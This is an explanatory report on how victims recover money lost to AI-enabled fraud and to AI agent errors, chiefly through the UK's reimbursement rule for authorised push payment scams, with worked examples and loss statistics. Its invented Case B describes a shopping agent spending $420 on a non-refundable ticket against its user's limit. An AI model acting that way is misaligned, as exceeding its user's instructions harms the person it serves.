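# Redress for people harmed by AI-enabled fraud and by the errors of AI agents

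## The two kinds of harm and the steps of a claim

Redress is a remedy for harm that has already happened, such as a refund, a correction, an apology or a reversed decision. People who lose money through artificial intelligence (AI) mostly seek redress for one of two kinds of harm. In AI-enabled fraud, a criminal uses AI to deceive the victim, for example by cloning a relative's voice. In an agent error, an AI agent (a system that takes actions for its user, such as buying goods or moving money) loses money by doing something its user never asked for, with no fraudster involved.

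In either situation the victim has to use routes that mostly predate the technology, such as a bank's refund process, a card dispute, an ombudsman (a free independent body that decides disputes between customers and firms), a court, a platform's complaint process or a report to the police or another authority. Whether a route works usually depends less on the AI than on who made the payment, which payment system carried the money and how soon the victim noticed. As of December 2026, the best evidence on how victims fare comes from the United Kingdom, where banks have had to refund most tricked customers since October 2024.

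### How criminals use AI

Criminals ran impersonation scams before AI, for example by phoning victims and pretending to be police officers. AI makes the pretence cheaper and more convincing. Voice-cloning software can produce new speech in a person's voice from a recording, which a criminal can often take from a social media video. Similar tools put a known face into a faked video. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says the FBI's list of AI-enabled methods also includes fake social media profiles and forged identity documents.

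AI-run conversations get less attention than cloned voices but may matter as much. A language model can chat with hundreds of victims at once for weeks, which suits scams that depend on patience. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, put the average romance scam of 2025 at 9.7 payments, because the criminal first builds trust with small requests.

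Criminals also use AI to deceive banks. In a foreword to the same report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes and invented identities to pass the checks for opening an account. Both companies sell defences against such fraud, which is a reason for some caution. The point matters for redress because stolen money needs an account to go to, and the bank that opened that account may have made a mistake of its own.

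Case A, an invented example, shows how this looks to a victim. A woman in Manchester answers a call from an unknown number and hears her son's voice. The voice says he has crashed a hire car, his phone is broken, and he needs £4,000 tonight. She uses her banking app to send the money by Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, to an account at another British bank. An hour later her son rings from his own phone, and she learns that there was no crash and that the earlier voice was a clone.

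### When there is no criminal

In Case B, also invented, a man tells a shopping agent to buy a refundable plane ticket for under $150. The agent buys a non-refundable one for $420, using the card he has saved with it.

He is luckier than the woman in Manchester in that his money went to an airline, which has a name, an address and the means to pay it back. But he is worse off in other ways. He chose the tool, gave it his card and accepted its terms. The airline sold exactly the ticket that the agent ordered, and his card issuer (the bank or company that gave him the card) approved a payment made with valid details. The deployer, the business that offered him the agent, may blame the developer, the company that built the underlying system, and the developer may blame the way he phrased the request.

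It is also not obvious what went wrong. The agent might have misread the fare conditions, lost track of the price limit partway through a long task, or found no refundable fare under $150 and treated the limit as a preference when it should have stopped and asked. The man sees the same $420 charge in each case, but the cause could well change who ought to pay.

Even the size of his loss is open to argument. If he takes the flight, he has overpaid by at least $270 and lost the right to cancel. If he cannot travel, he has lost the whole $420. The woman's loss is £4,000, and nobody will dispute the sum.

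### From notice to recovery

Nearly every route takes a claim through the same steps, though the person doing the work changes from one route to another.

The victim first gives notice. Speed matters because criminals move stolen money on. British payment firms share a platform on which the victim's bank can alert the bank that received the money, and UK Finance says this greatly increases the chance of freezing it. The woman in case A notices within the hour. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise, which makes any route with a deadline much harder to use. The man in case B will probably notice when the booking confirmation arrives, and it will be easier to persuade the airline that afternoon than in the week of the flight.

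The next step is to gather evidence. The woman can show a call log, a payment record and the account details she was given, and she can describe what the caller said. She almost certainly cannot prove that the voice was synthetic, since few people record their calls. She should not need to for a UK refund, because the conditions in *Check if you can get your money back after a scam*, guidance from the British charity Citizens Advice, concern how she paid, where the money went, how careful she was and whether she helped the bank's inquiry. The man needs his mandate (the recorded instructions and limits he gave the agent), the agent's log of what it did and the fare conditions on the booking. Some of this may be stored on the servers of the company he is complaining about.

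In case A, the woman's own bank then makes the first decision on her claim, which is a conflict of interest because the bank may also have to reimburse her. The man can ask the airline, the card issuer or the agent's provider, and each has a plausible reason to send him to one of the others.

If the decision favours the victim, payment follows. It can come from the bank's own funds or from money frozen in the receiving account, and UK Finance combines the two in its figures for money returned to victims. For the man, a cancelled booking or a replacement ticket might be as good as cash.

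Victims can usually appeal a decision that goes against them. In the UK a customer complains to the bank first. Citizens Advice says the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman after eight weeks without a resolution, or as soon as the bank sends its final response letter. An ombudsman who finds that the bank treated the customer unfairly has legal powers to put things right.

In the last step, which the victim usually doesn't see, whoever paid first tries to recover the money from someone else. After a disputed card purchase, for instance, the card provider can ask the seller's bank to return the money, a process called chargeback. A bank that has refunded a scam victim can try to recover the money from the firm that received it and, in theory, from the criminal. This matters to victims because a firm that expects to pass the loss on has less reason to fight the claim.

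### Who made the payment

When a bank decides a claim, most of the argument is about whether the customer authorised the payment. UK Finance classes a fraudulent payment as unauthorised when a third party makes it without the account holder's authorisation. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money personally. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and case A is a clear example.

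If a thief spends a customer's money, the bank has let a stranger into the account, and a refund is close to routine. UK Finance says banks refund almost all cases of card fraud. If the customer sends the money, the bank has followed a genuine instruction from the right person with the right passcode, and it can reasonably say that its security worked. The customer can just as reasonably answer that security is of little use if it lets £4,000 go to a stranger's new account.

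The same lie can lead to either an authorised or an unauthorised payment. Suppose the cloned voice in case A had asked the woman to read out a one-time passcode, and the criminal had used it to load her card onto his own phone and spend £4,000 in shops. The deception and the sum would be the same, but the payments would be unauthorised because the criminal made them. UK Finance describes criminals using passcodes this way after persuading people to share them. The woman's claim would be stronger at the outset, although her bank might argue that giving out the code was gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake.

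Case B fits neither definition well, because both assume a fraudster. If the man's consent covered whatever the agent chose to buy, the payment was authorised, but nobody tricked him, so it was not APP fraud. If his consent covered only refundable tickets under $150, the payment was unauthorised, but no thief was involved. The closest ordinary consumer advice comes from Citizens Advice, which tells people to contact their bank immediately if a debit card payment took more than they expected. That helps a little, but it was surely meant for shops and petrol pumps, and it leaves open what a bank should do when the customer gave the card to software.

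### What the loss totals count

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance's data for the first half of 2026, the latest British figures. APP fraud cost victims £316m across 138,345 cases, up 22% on the same months of 2025. Unauthorised fraud cost £343.5m, down 2%, across 1.64 million incidents. The average loss was roughly £2,300 for an APP case and £210 for an unauthorised one. The woman's £4,000 loss is therefore larger than most, but not unusual. Payment firms returned 65% of the APP losses, a rate that includes international transfers and larger companies, which the UK refund rule does not protect.

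In the United States, the usual source is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. The loss total is not comparable with the British one because the FBI adds up what complainants say they lost, to ransomware and extortion as well as to scams, whereas UK Finance counts only cases that its members have confirmed.

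The recorded total for investment fraud losses in Britain depends heavily on the counting method. UK Finance recorded £221.5m for 2025, while Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* gives a police figure of £879.8m for the same year, about four times as much. Anyone who gives a percentage for AI's share of fraud therefore has to say which total they used.

There is no such percentage for the UK. UK Finance breaks down APP fraud by eight scam types, six payment types and four banking channels, and separately by where scams begin, such as online or by phone. None of these breakdowns records whether the criminal used AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* nonetheless tied the 2025 rise to AI, citing UK Finance's view that the technology had lowered the barrier to entry for criminals. The consumer group Which? saw in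 the same figures "the growing sophistication of AI-driven scams".

They may be right, but this is hard to show from the 2025 data. Voice cloning is used for impersonation, and UK Finance found that impersonation losses fell. Losses to scams in which criminals posed as police or bank staff fell 18% to £55.5m, and losses to other impersonation scams fell slightly to £36.9m, the lowest since 2020. The growth came from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams (in which the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum that never arrives), where losses together rose 35% to £437m. AI could be contributing to these too, through faked celebrity adverts or chatbots that can message victims around the clock. UK Finance also notes that many of the investment and romance cases logged in 2025 probably started well before that year.

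Losses to scams like case A also look small, at least at one bank. Santander said its customers lost £160,000 in the first half of 2026 to "Hi Dad" scams, in which a criminal poses as the victim's child. Its customers lost about £36m to APP scams of all kinds in the same period. The "Hi Dad" figure does not separate cloned voices from other methods.

The 2025 edition of the FBI's cybercrime report is the first to label complaints "AI Related", in addition to recording the type of crime. The label covers 22,364 complaints and $893m in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss was almost $40,000 for labelled complaints, against $20,699 for complaints in general, probably because so many of the labelled ones concern investments. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632m of the labelled losses.

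The label goes on complaints that refer to AI, so it depends on what victims noticed and thought to mention. The FBI says the true figures could be higher, and victims are less likely to suspect a clone when it is convincing. There is probably some overcounting too, because a person who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme has good reason to mention AI even if humans wrote the whole pitch. A net undercount seems much more likely, but nobody can say how large it is, so the 4% is best read as the share of reported losses in which the victim mentioned AI.

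Neither count includes agent errors. UK Finance collects data on fraud, and the FBI's list of 26 crime types has no category for a loss without a criminal. If the man in case B reported his $420 ticket to the FBI, the closest category would be "Other".

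## The UK rule that banks must refund tricked customers

The woman in case A sent £4,000 to a criminal after hearing a clone of her son's voice. She can claim under a refund scheme that Parliament required in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Her bank must normally refund her within five business days and can then collect half of the refund from the bank that received the money. The scheme covers payments made on or after 7 October 2024.

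The Payment Systems Regulator worked out the details. It required Pay.UK, the not-for-profit company that operates Faster Payments, to write the refund duty into that system's rules, and ordered the payment firms using the system to follow them. The Bank of England adopted nearly identical rules for CHAPS, which it runs and which consumers use mainly for large or urgent payments. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), a consolidated policy statement (PS25/5), explains the policy. Pay.UK's *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) set out the procedure and take precedence if the two conflict.

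### The voluntary code that came before

Before the new scheme, victims relied on the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, a voluntary set of refund standards that covered only customers of firms that had signed it. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the new scheme requires the firms it covers to give refunds and makes the sending and receiving firms share liability. The code can still matter for payments made before 7 October 2024. If a scam ran across that date, the new scheme requires refunds only for the later payments.

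Shortly before the scheme started, the regulator cut the maximum refund from £415,000 per claim to £85,000 because very large refunds could put some payment firms at financial risk. FF News noted that the original cap was also the most that the Financial Ombudsman could award. The regulator expected the lower cap to allow full refunds for 99.8% of scams by number but only 90% by value, with the remaining 0.2% of scams accounting for about a tenth of the money. The £85,000 cap matched the limit on deposit protection at the time, but the regulator has said it will not follow that limit automatically.

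### Which payments qualify

The scheme protects individuals, charities with an annual income below £1m, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2m. It covers payments that the customer authorised and that went by Faster Payments or CHAPS from one UK account to another that the customer does not control. The customer must also have been wrong about who would receive the money or what it was for. The woman in Manchester thought she was helping her son after a car crash, so her payment qualifies.

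PS25/5 covers every type of authorised push payment (APP) fraud regardless of the criminal's methods, so it applies equally to scams that use a cloned voice, a human impersonator or a forged letter.

A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud, is claiming dishonestly, or was paying for something unlawful. It can also refuse if she reports the scam more than 13 months after the last payment in the claim. Someone who sent money to a fake partner over two years can therefore claim for the early payments too, if she reports the scam within 13 months of the last one and made the payments after the refund rule took effect. Discovering the scam late does not extend the deadline.

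### From the report to the refund

Pay.UK's rules give the woman's bank two business hours to notify the receiving bank, and business hours run from 9am to 5pm on working days. If she reports the scam at 9pm on a Friday, her bank has until 11am on Monday. The receiving bank may be alerted sooner if her bank uses the industry's shared alert platform.

The receiving bank then has until the end of Wednesday, the third business day after her report, to send any relevant information. Her bank alone decides the claim, but it can't complete its assessment before then unless the receiving bank replies sooner. Her bank may refund her immediately and finish the assessment afterwards, but if it finds that the payment did not qualify, it can't ask the receiving bank for half of the refund.

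The refund is due by the following Friday, five business days after she reported. Her bank can pause that period, which the regulator calls stopping the clock, only while it waits for information it has requested for one of these purposes:

- to assess the claim, from the customer or the receiving firm
- to check whether the customer was vulnerable
- to confirm that a claims company really represents the customer
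- to investigate evidence that the claimant is committing fraud
- to trace a scam that passed through several firms

The bank can pause as often as it needs to, but it must decide and close the claim by the end of the 35th business day, which is seven weeks after her report if there are no bank holidays. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), firms closed 82% of claims within five business days in the scheme's first 18 months. If the bank refuses, it must explain why in writing, and she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman. The regulator also made firms add the refund right to their customer contracts by 9 April 2025, so a customer can enforce it in court.

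After refunding the victim, her bank asks the receiving firm for its contribution, which is due within another five business days. The regulator argues that the receiving firm should contribute because it provides the account the criminal uses and so needs a financial reason to look for such accounts. If the money passes through a money mule (someone whose account criminals use to move stolen funds), the Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* put the cost on the victim's firm and the mule's firm, and firms further down the chain pay nothing.

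The receiving bank owes nothing, however, for a refund that the sending bank makes after closing the claim, even if an ombudsman or court ordered it. Accepting the woman's claim costs her bank £1,950, as the next calculation shows. Rejecting it costs the bank nothing if she gives up, but roughly £3,900 if she appeals and wins. On these figures, rejection is cheaper for the bank if fewer than half of the customers it turns away would go on to win. These figures leave out the cost of handling disputes and the risk of trouble with regulators, which may well be enough to change the answer.

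### How the £4,000 divides

The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim. The regulator allowed this because it thought people who were sure of a refund might take less care. There is no minimum claim, but a firm that deducts the full £100 owes nothing to someone who lost £90.

If the customer is not vulnerable, the receiving firm's half of the 50:50 split is calculated as if the sending firm had charged a £100 excess, whether or not it did. For a loss of L pounds, up to the £85,000 cap, the receiving firm therefore owes half of (L − 100). If the sending firm charges an excess of E pounds, the victim receives L − E, and the sending firm pays the part of that refund not covered by the receiving firm.

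For case A, this gives:

| What the woman's bank does | She receives | Her bank bears | The receiving bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the full £100 excess | £3,900 | £1,950 | £1,950 |
| Charges £50 | £3,950 | £2,000 | £1,950 |
| Chooses to charge nothing | £4,000 | £2,050 | £1,950 |
| Cannot charge because she is vulnerable | £4,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

A bank that chooses to waive the excess therefore pays the whole £100 itself, so it has a modest reason to charge it. Banks cannot charge the excess to vulnerable customers, and the regulator has clarified that the receiving firm must then pay half of the full refund.

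If she had sent £3,000 to one bank and £1,000 to another, the two banks would share the £1,950 in the same proportions, paying £1,462.50 and £487.50. The cap applies before the excess is subtracted, so a person who lost £100,000 would receive £84,900, or £85,000 without an excess. A bank may refund more than the cap, but it can't recover any of the extra from the receiving bank.

Sometimes the receiving bank recovers the stolen money. If it recovered all £4,000 after the woman had received £3,900, each bank would get back its £1,950 and she would get the last £100. If it returned the money before any refund, she would get the whole £4,000.

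### The standard of caution

A careless customer can still get a refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) lists four things a firm may expect of its customers: to consider warnings from the firm or the police, to report a scam promptly, to answer reasonable requests for information, and to agree to a police report. The regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) narrowed the test for gross negligence to these four points, and firms may not add to them in their terms and conditions.

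To refuse a refund because a customer broke one of the four rules, the firm must prove that the customer did so through gross negligence, which the regulator regards as worse than ordinary negligence in common law. PS25/5 describes it as a "significant degree of carelessness", while the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 5* (2024), a set of slides for a June 2024 industry briefing, uses "very significant". Neither phrase helps much with borderline cases, but both set a high bar. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months.

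The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) is also lenient about customers' other duties. A customer who reports late because she went to the police first has not been grossly negligent. Reluctance to answer the bank's questions does not automatically count against someone who finds the subject distressing, and banks may not use such questions to wear claimants down.

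The exception does not apply if the customer was vulnerable when making at least one of the payments and this materially affected their ability to protect themselves. A customer is vulnerable if personal circumstances, which can be temporary, make them especially susceptible to harm. The bank must consider how those circumstances affected the customer's ability to resist the particular scam. A recently bereaved victim of a romance scam might well qualify, while a victim with a physical disability that had no effect on their judgement might not. Vulnerable customers also pay no excess, but the £85,000 cap and the 13-month limit still apply to them.

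Under the guidance, a firm may consider a customer's history of falling for similar scams as evidence of gross negligence. The regulator also tells firms that such a history may be a sign of vulnerability, which would rule out a refusal. The same history could therefore help or hurt a claim, depending on how the bank interprets it.

### Ignored warnings and convincing clones

In a variation of case A, the woman's banking app warns her before the £4,000 leaves that criminals sometimes impersonate relatives, and she taps "continue". If the app shows this message for most payments to new people, her bank can't rely on it to refuse a refund. The regulator requires a warning to be specific to the customer, the scam and the transaction, and a routine pop-up is none of these, so she still receives £3,900 or £4,000.

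Now suppose the bank holds the payment and an employee calls her. He tells her that the account looks suspicious, that the bank thinks this is very probably a scam, that criminals can clone voices, and that she should call her son on his usual number. She insists on paying. Her claim is then at serious risk, but the regulator has told firms not to treat paying despite a warning as automatic proof of gross negligence. They must consider how specific the warning was, how certain it sounded, how complex the scam was, including any psychological manipulation, and whether they should have stopped the payment themselves.

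If the mother listened to the warning, thought about it and still believed the voice she had known for thirty years, she could also argue that she did "have regard" to it, which the regulator explains as taking account of a warning and weighing it before deciding. The bank would reply that anyone who had really weighed the warning would have made a one-minute phone call. The rules have no partial refund for a customer who was somewhat careless, so if the bank proves gross negligence, it owes her nothing.

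Neither the guidance nor PS25/5 mentions AI or voice cloning. A convincing clone helps her claim mainly by making the scam more complex, because the better the imitation, the harder it is to call her grossly careless for believing it. None of the four duties requires a customer to check who is calling, so if the bank gave no proper warning, it can't refuse a refund on the ground that she should have spotted the fake or rung her son.

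Wider awareness of voice cloning could eventually work against victims. A bank that knows about the technique can write a warning specific enough to count against a customer who ignores it, and that customer will look more careless than one who had never heard of cloned voices. Banks and ombudsmen will have to judge this case by case unless the regulator addresses AI. The question is becoming more common. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites Report Fraud's finding of a 370% rise in reports that identify AI as an enabler of the fraud.

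### Payments outside the scheme

Suppose instead that the cloned voice asks the woman to send the money to a Spanish bank account. She has no right to a refund under the scheme, although her bank may choose to help. The scheme covers only payments to accounts in the UK. The practical reason is that Pay.UK's rules do not bind a Spanish bank, so nobody could make it pay half the refund. If the criminal lives in Spain but gives her a UK sort code and account number, the payment can still qualify.

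If the voice asks for cryptocurrency, she sends £4,000 to her own account at a crypto exchange, buys coins and transfers them to the criminal. She has no claim under the scheme because her bank transfer went to an account she controlled and the loss happened on a different payment system. The 2023 Act tied the refund duty to Faster Payments, so it also excludes card payments, which have their own dispute process.

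Transfers between accounts that a customer controls fall outside the scheme because the customer still has the money. Under Pay.UK's definition, a consumer controls an account if they can make payments from it, so having their name on it is not enough. If a criminal opened an account in the woman's name and kept the password, her transfer into it could qualify. That would depend on who could log in, so it would help her to save any messages that show who had access.

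A scam that involves several steps can still qualify. If she moves the £4,000 from her main bank to her own account at a second UK bank and pays the criminal's UK account from there, the payment to the criminal qualifies. She has to claim from the second bank because the scam payment began there. Many victims would probably ring the first bank, which feels like where things went wrong.

The regulator also excludes civil disputes, in which a customer has paid a genuine supplier who delivers late, badly or not at all. It reasons that nobody deceived the customer and that consumer law already covers the problem. A buyer whose sofa never arrives can't easily tell whether the shop is fraudulent or failing, so the regulator published separate guidance to help firms distinguish scams from civil disputes. The law firm Foot Anstey summarises it in *PSR publishes final guidance on identifying APP scams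 and civil disputes*. Payments to or from accounts at credit unions, municipal banks and national savings banks don't qualify either.

The scheme also excludes payments a criminal makes after taking control of the victim's account, though the separate rules on unauthorised payments may cover them.

AI agents create a gap between the two sets of rules. The definition of an APP scam requires someone to deceive the consumer into transferring funds. If a fake shop fools an agent while the agent's owner is asleep, the criminal has deceived software, and the owner may never have seen the payment. The regulator's closest answer concerns an accountant or lawyer who pays a fraudster for a client. It allows a claim if the client personally authorised the payment order, so a general instruction to "pay my bills" may not be enough. RUSI also asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent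 into paying. Case B, a card payment with no criminal involved, is outside the scheme.

### Changes in 2026

The refund, the cap and the excess worked the same way in December 2026 as when the rule began. Pay.UK issued a new version of its rules on 1 May 2026, mostly to tidy the wording. The most significant addition concerns what it calls victim beneficiaries, who receive money that a criminal has tricked another victim into sending, then pass it on with some of their own. Pay.UK warns that money laundering laws may restrict how much banks can refund in such cases.

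Bigger changes may follow. The consultancy Frontier Economics published its *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) in July, and the Payment Systems Regulator responded with its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). The regulator intends to consult formally in December 2026 on claims that firms can't resolve within 35 business days and on "returns from investment", which presumably means the small payouts that investment fraudsters make to keep victims interested. It will also consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. Over the summer it planned to discuss the 13-month limit and some types of investment scam with the industry and consumer groups.

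The roadmap has no item on AI, though new guidance on the standard of caution would be an obvious place to address cloned voices. The regulator expects to publish its decision in May 2027, with any changes taking effect within six months. Another body may be in charge by then, because the Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in May 2026, would transfer the regulator's functions to the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks' treatment of customers. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud victims get £243 million back as PSR marks a year of progress*, the bill preserves the substance and scope of those functions.

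## What the UK rule has changed for victims

Victims of APP fraud in the UK have probably got back a larger share of their money since October 2024, and they seem to have lost less in the rule's first year. Both findings come from the evaluation the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned from Frontier Economics, and both depend heavily on which losses are counted and how they are dated.

The regulator used its legal powers to make 23 payment firms, which handle about 95% of Faster Payments, supply monthly figures for April 2023 to September 2025. Frontier also held 25 interviews with payment firms, consumer groups, fraud-technology companies and others. Frontier had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once and it judged that no other country was similar enough for comparison. So it compared the periods before and after the rule and checked whether the pattern fitted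 the new incentives.

### What share of the money comes back

By Frontier's measure, firms returned 54% of confirmed losses before the rule and 65% after it. Other official and industry sources report 88%, 97%, 64% or 61%, mainly because they divide by different totals.

The Payment Systems Regulator's online dashboard (2026) records about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026. Firms accepted 301,500 of them (69%) as reimbursable and returned £316m, or 88% of the money lost in those accepted claims. This implies losses of about £359m, or roughly £1,190 per accepted claim, and an average refund of roughly £1,050. The £316m returned is unrelated to the £316m that victims lost in the first half of 2026.

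The 88% leaves out the 136,800 claims that firms rejected. Some of those were disputes with genuine traders, and others were scams that the rule does not cover. The dashboard does not give the value of the rejected claims, but if they were as large on average as the accepted ones, firms returned only about 60% of the money that customers claimed.

The Payment Systems Regulator's July 2026 response to the evaluation gives the highest reimbursement rate, 97% of in-scope claims, but doesn't give the denominator. The dashboard's denominator includes some money that firms need not refund, such as the £100 excess and losses above the £85,000 cap. Excluding that money would raise the dashboard's 88% rate, which may be how the regulator reached 97%. Frontier's 97% is a different measure, the share of claims that firms closed within 35 business days.

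| Rate | Money returned | Divided by | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | £316m under the scheme | Losses in claims that firms accepted, about £359m | 18 months to March 2026 | Payment Systems Regulator |
| 97% | Refunds on "in-scope" claims | No base given | No period given | Payment Systems Regulator |
| 65% | Refunds under the scheme | All confirmed losses over Faster Payments, including refused claims and, at most firms, payments to crypto exchanges | January to September 2025 | Frontier Economics |
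| 64% | £320m | £500m of personal APP losses, including international payments | 2025 | Frontier Economics, from UK Finance data |
| 61% | £241m | £399m on the same basis (the rounded amounts give 60%) | 2024 | Payment Systems Regulator, from UK Finance data |

Case A shows how the choice of base affects the rates. If the woman's bank refunds £3,900 of her £4,000, every rate in the table improves. If it refuses because it finds she was grossly negligent, her claim is excluded from the 88% rate but counts as a total loss in the 65% rate. If she had sent the money to Spain and got nothing back, only UK Finance's totals would include her loss.

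The regulator compares its 88% with the 61% for 2024, but warns that the comparison is only indicative. The comparison overstates the rule's effect because the two figures are calculated on such different bases. UK Finance's figures show no clear improvement. Firms returned 68% of personal losses in 2023, about 60% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the gap between those figures and its own mainly to transfers within a single bank, crypto payments, recovered money and the dating of claims. Its measure is probably better for a before-and-after comparison, since UK Finance's 2025 total includes many payments that victims made before the rule began. But Frontier had to use a different dataset for refunds after October 2024, so the rise of 11 percentage points is less certain than it looks.

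### How much depends on the bank

Individual firms returned between 21% and 94% of their customers' confirmed losses in the first nine months of 2025. Firms that had signed the old voluntary code returned 73% on average, up from 64% before the rule. Firms that had not signed it returned 35%, up from 16%. Customers of non-signatories have gained more, but they still get back less than half as much of each pound lost as customers of signatories.

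Some of the spread in banks' reimbursement rates comes from poor records and some from the kinds of scam their customers fall for. If a bank's customers often send money to crypto exchanges, its reimbursement rate will be low even if it follows the rule perfectly, because most firms include those losses in their data.

Frontier Economics also found that firms judged similar claims differently. One firm refused 28% of claims by value for lack of caution, while most of the larger firms refused under 1%. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claims as coming from vulnerable customers. Five firms rejected about a fifth of claims by value as civil disputes, and others rejected 2% or less. A consumer group described two cases with the same facts in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused. Whether the woman in Manchester gets £3,900 back could therefore depend on which bank she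 uses.

The late cut in the maximum refund has so far cost victims less than the regulator expected. In the first year, the firms in Frontier's sample accepted 108 claims above £85,000. Victims were not refunded £5.3m above the cap, and the original limit would have covered £4.9m of that. The regulator had expected the cut to reduce mandatory refunds by about £30m a year. The cost may well grow, because large investment scams often take more than a year to be discovered.

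### The fall in losses

To measure fraud itself, Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only those that victims reported within six months. Without that limit, recent months would seem to have less fraud than older ones because fewer victims had reported it yet. In 2023, the six-month window captured 80% of reported losses.

Frontier then fitted this model to the monthly totals:

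losses in a month = a + b₁ × (January to September 2024) + b₂ × (October 2024 onwards) + summer adjustments + error

Each bracket equals 1 for months in that period and 0 otherwise. The constant a is the average monthly loss from April to December 2023, before firms knew the final details of the policy. The coefficient b₁ covers the months when firms were preparing, and b₂ measures the change after the rule began. The summer adjustments allow for a peak in losses each year between June and September.

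Frontier estimated that losses were £6.1m a month lower after the rule, a fall of 21% or £73m a year. The monthly estimate rises to £7.0m if the preparation period starts three months earlier and falls to £5.5m if it starts three months later. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1m sent by Faster Payments, so a drop in ordinary payments can't explain the result.

The number of scam payments fell less, and only temporarily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the rule and 34,700 afterwards, but by June 2025 it had reached 44,600, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from low-value purchase scams. Some firms said fraudsters had begun asking for several small payments after banks tightened their checks on large ones.

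### Whether the rule caused it

The best evidence that the rule reduced fraud comes from comparing firms. Before October 2024, receiving firms paid nothing towards refunds, even under the voluntary code. They now pay half of each refund. If this changed their behaviour, the firms that received the most stolen money should have improved the most, and they did. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none. Outgoing fraud followed a similar but less consistent pattern.

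The interviews support this. One firm outside the voluntary code said its chief executive had led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability. It then bought better detection software and held risky payments for longer, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. A firm that had signed the code said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its controls on money mules at that time.

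But firms with poor controls also have the most room to improve, and some would have caught up anyway. A firm that had an unusually bad 2023 by chance would also tend to look better afterwards, even if it did nothing. Chance can't account for much of the improvement, because the worst firms were receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best, relative to their payments, but ordinary catching up might account for more.

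A harder problem is that losses were already falling before the rule started. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts losses in the first half of 2024 at £145m, 18% less than a year earlier, and Finextra's *APP fraud declines in H1; card not present cases up by 26%* (2024) reports a fall in UK Finance's data for the same months. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, since the regulator had published its outline in June 2023. But those totals generally count a scam when the victim makes a claim, so some of the fall must reflect fewer scams in 2023. Frontier's baseline covers only nine months, too few to show whether fraud was already declining.

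Frontier concludes that the rule was a key driver of the fall and "at least partially" caused it. The Payment Systems Regulator dropped that qualification in its announcement and described the fall as "due to the policy".

### Where the fraud may have gone

Criminals can respond to tighter checks by using payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that personal customers' losses to international APP scams rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025, after barely changing between 2020 and 2023. Claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. A criminal who can no longer keep a British account open has a reason to ask for a transfer abroad, and most of the people Frontier interviewed believed that some fraud had moved elsewhere.

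The figures for crypto payments are harder to interpret. Estimated losses to scams that went through crypto exchanges rose from £59m in 2023 to £153m in 2025. But the growth began before the regulator had settled the policy, and losses have fallen slightly since the rule took effect. Most firms included these payments in the data behind the 21% fall, so that figure already reflects much of the rise. A few firms left them out, and for those firms any switch to crypto would look like a reduction in fraud.

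Losses to unauthorised fraud hardly changed between 2023 (£709m) and 2025 (£703m), so there is little sign that criminals switched to it in large numbers. It remains uncertain how much fraud was displaced, because international losses might have risen without the rule, and better monitoring of outgoing payments may also have stopped some transfers abroad.

### Carelessness and false claims

Before the rule, some people in the industry predicted that customers would take less care if they expected a refund, a problem economists call moral hazard. Frontier found no evidence of this, although its tests were weak. Repeat claims have been rising, but the rise started before the rule and has not obviously sped up. Only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund right, so most people had no reason to take less care because of it. Customers may become less careful as awareness grows.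 In the same survey, 53% of people who had previously received a refund were confident of getting their money back another time, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

Firms refuse about 3% of claims for lack of caution, but this low rate is less reassuring than it seems. They did not record such refusals before the rule, so the rate cannot be compared with an earlier one, and some firms say the test is so strict that they never use it. Among the firms that do use it, the most common reason for refusal was that the customer had not answered requests for information, which happens after the scam and is weak evidence of how carefully the customer paid.

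If moral hazard exists, it will probably appear first in small purchases. One firm complained to Frontier that buyers don't need to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook if their bank will refund them within a day. The number of purchase scam payments has risen by more than 10% since the rule began. This is equally consistent with buyers taking less care and with criminals switching to small sums that banks rarely stop. Consumer groups firmly rejected the idea that refunds had changed behaviour.

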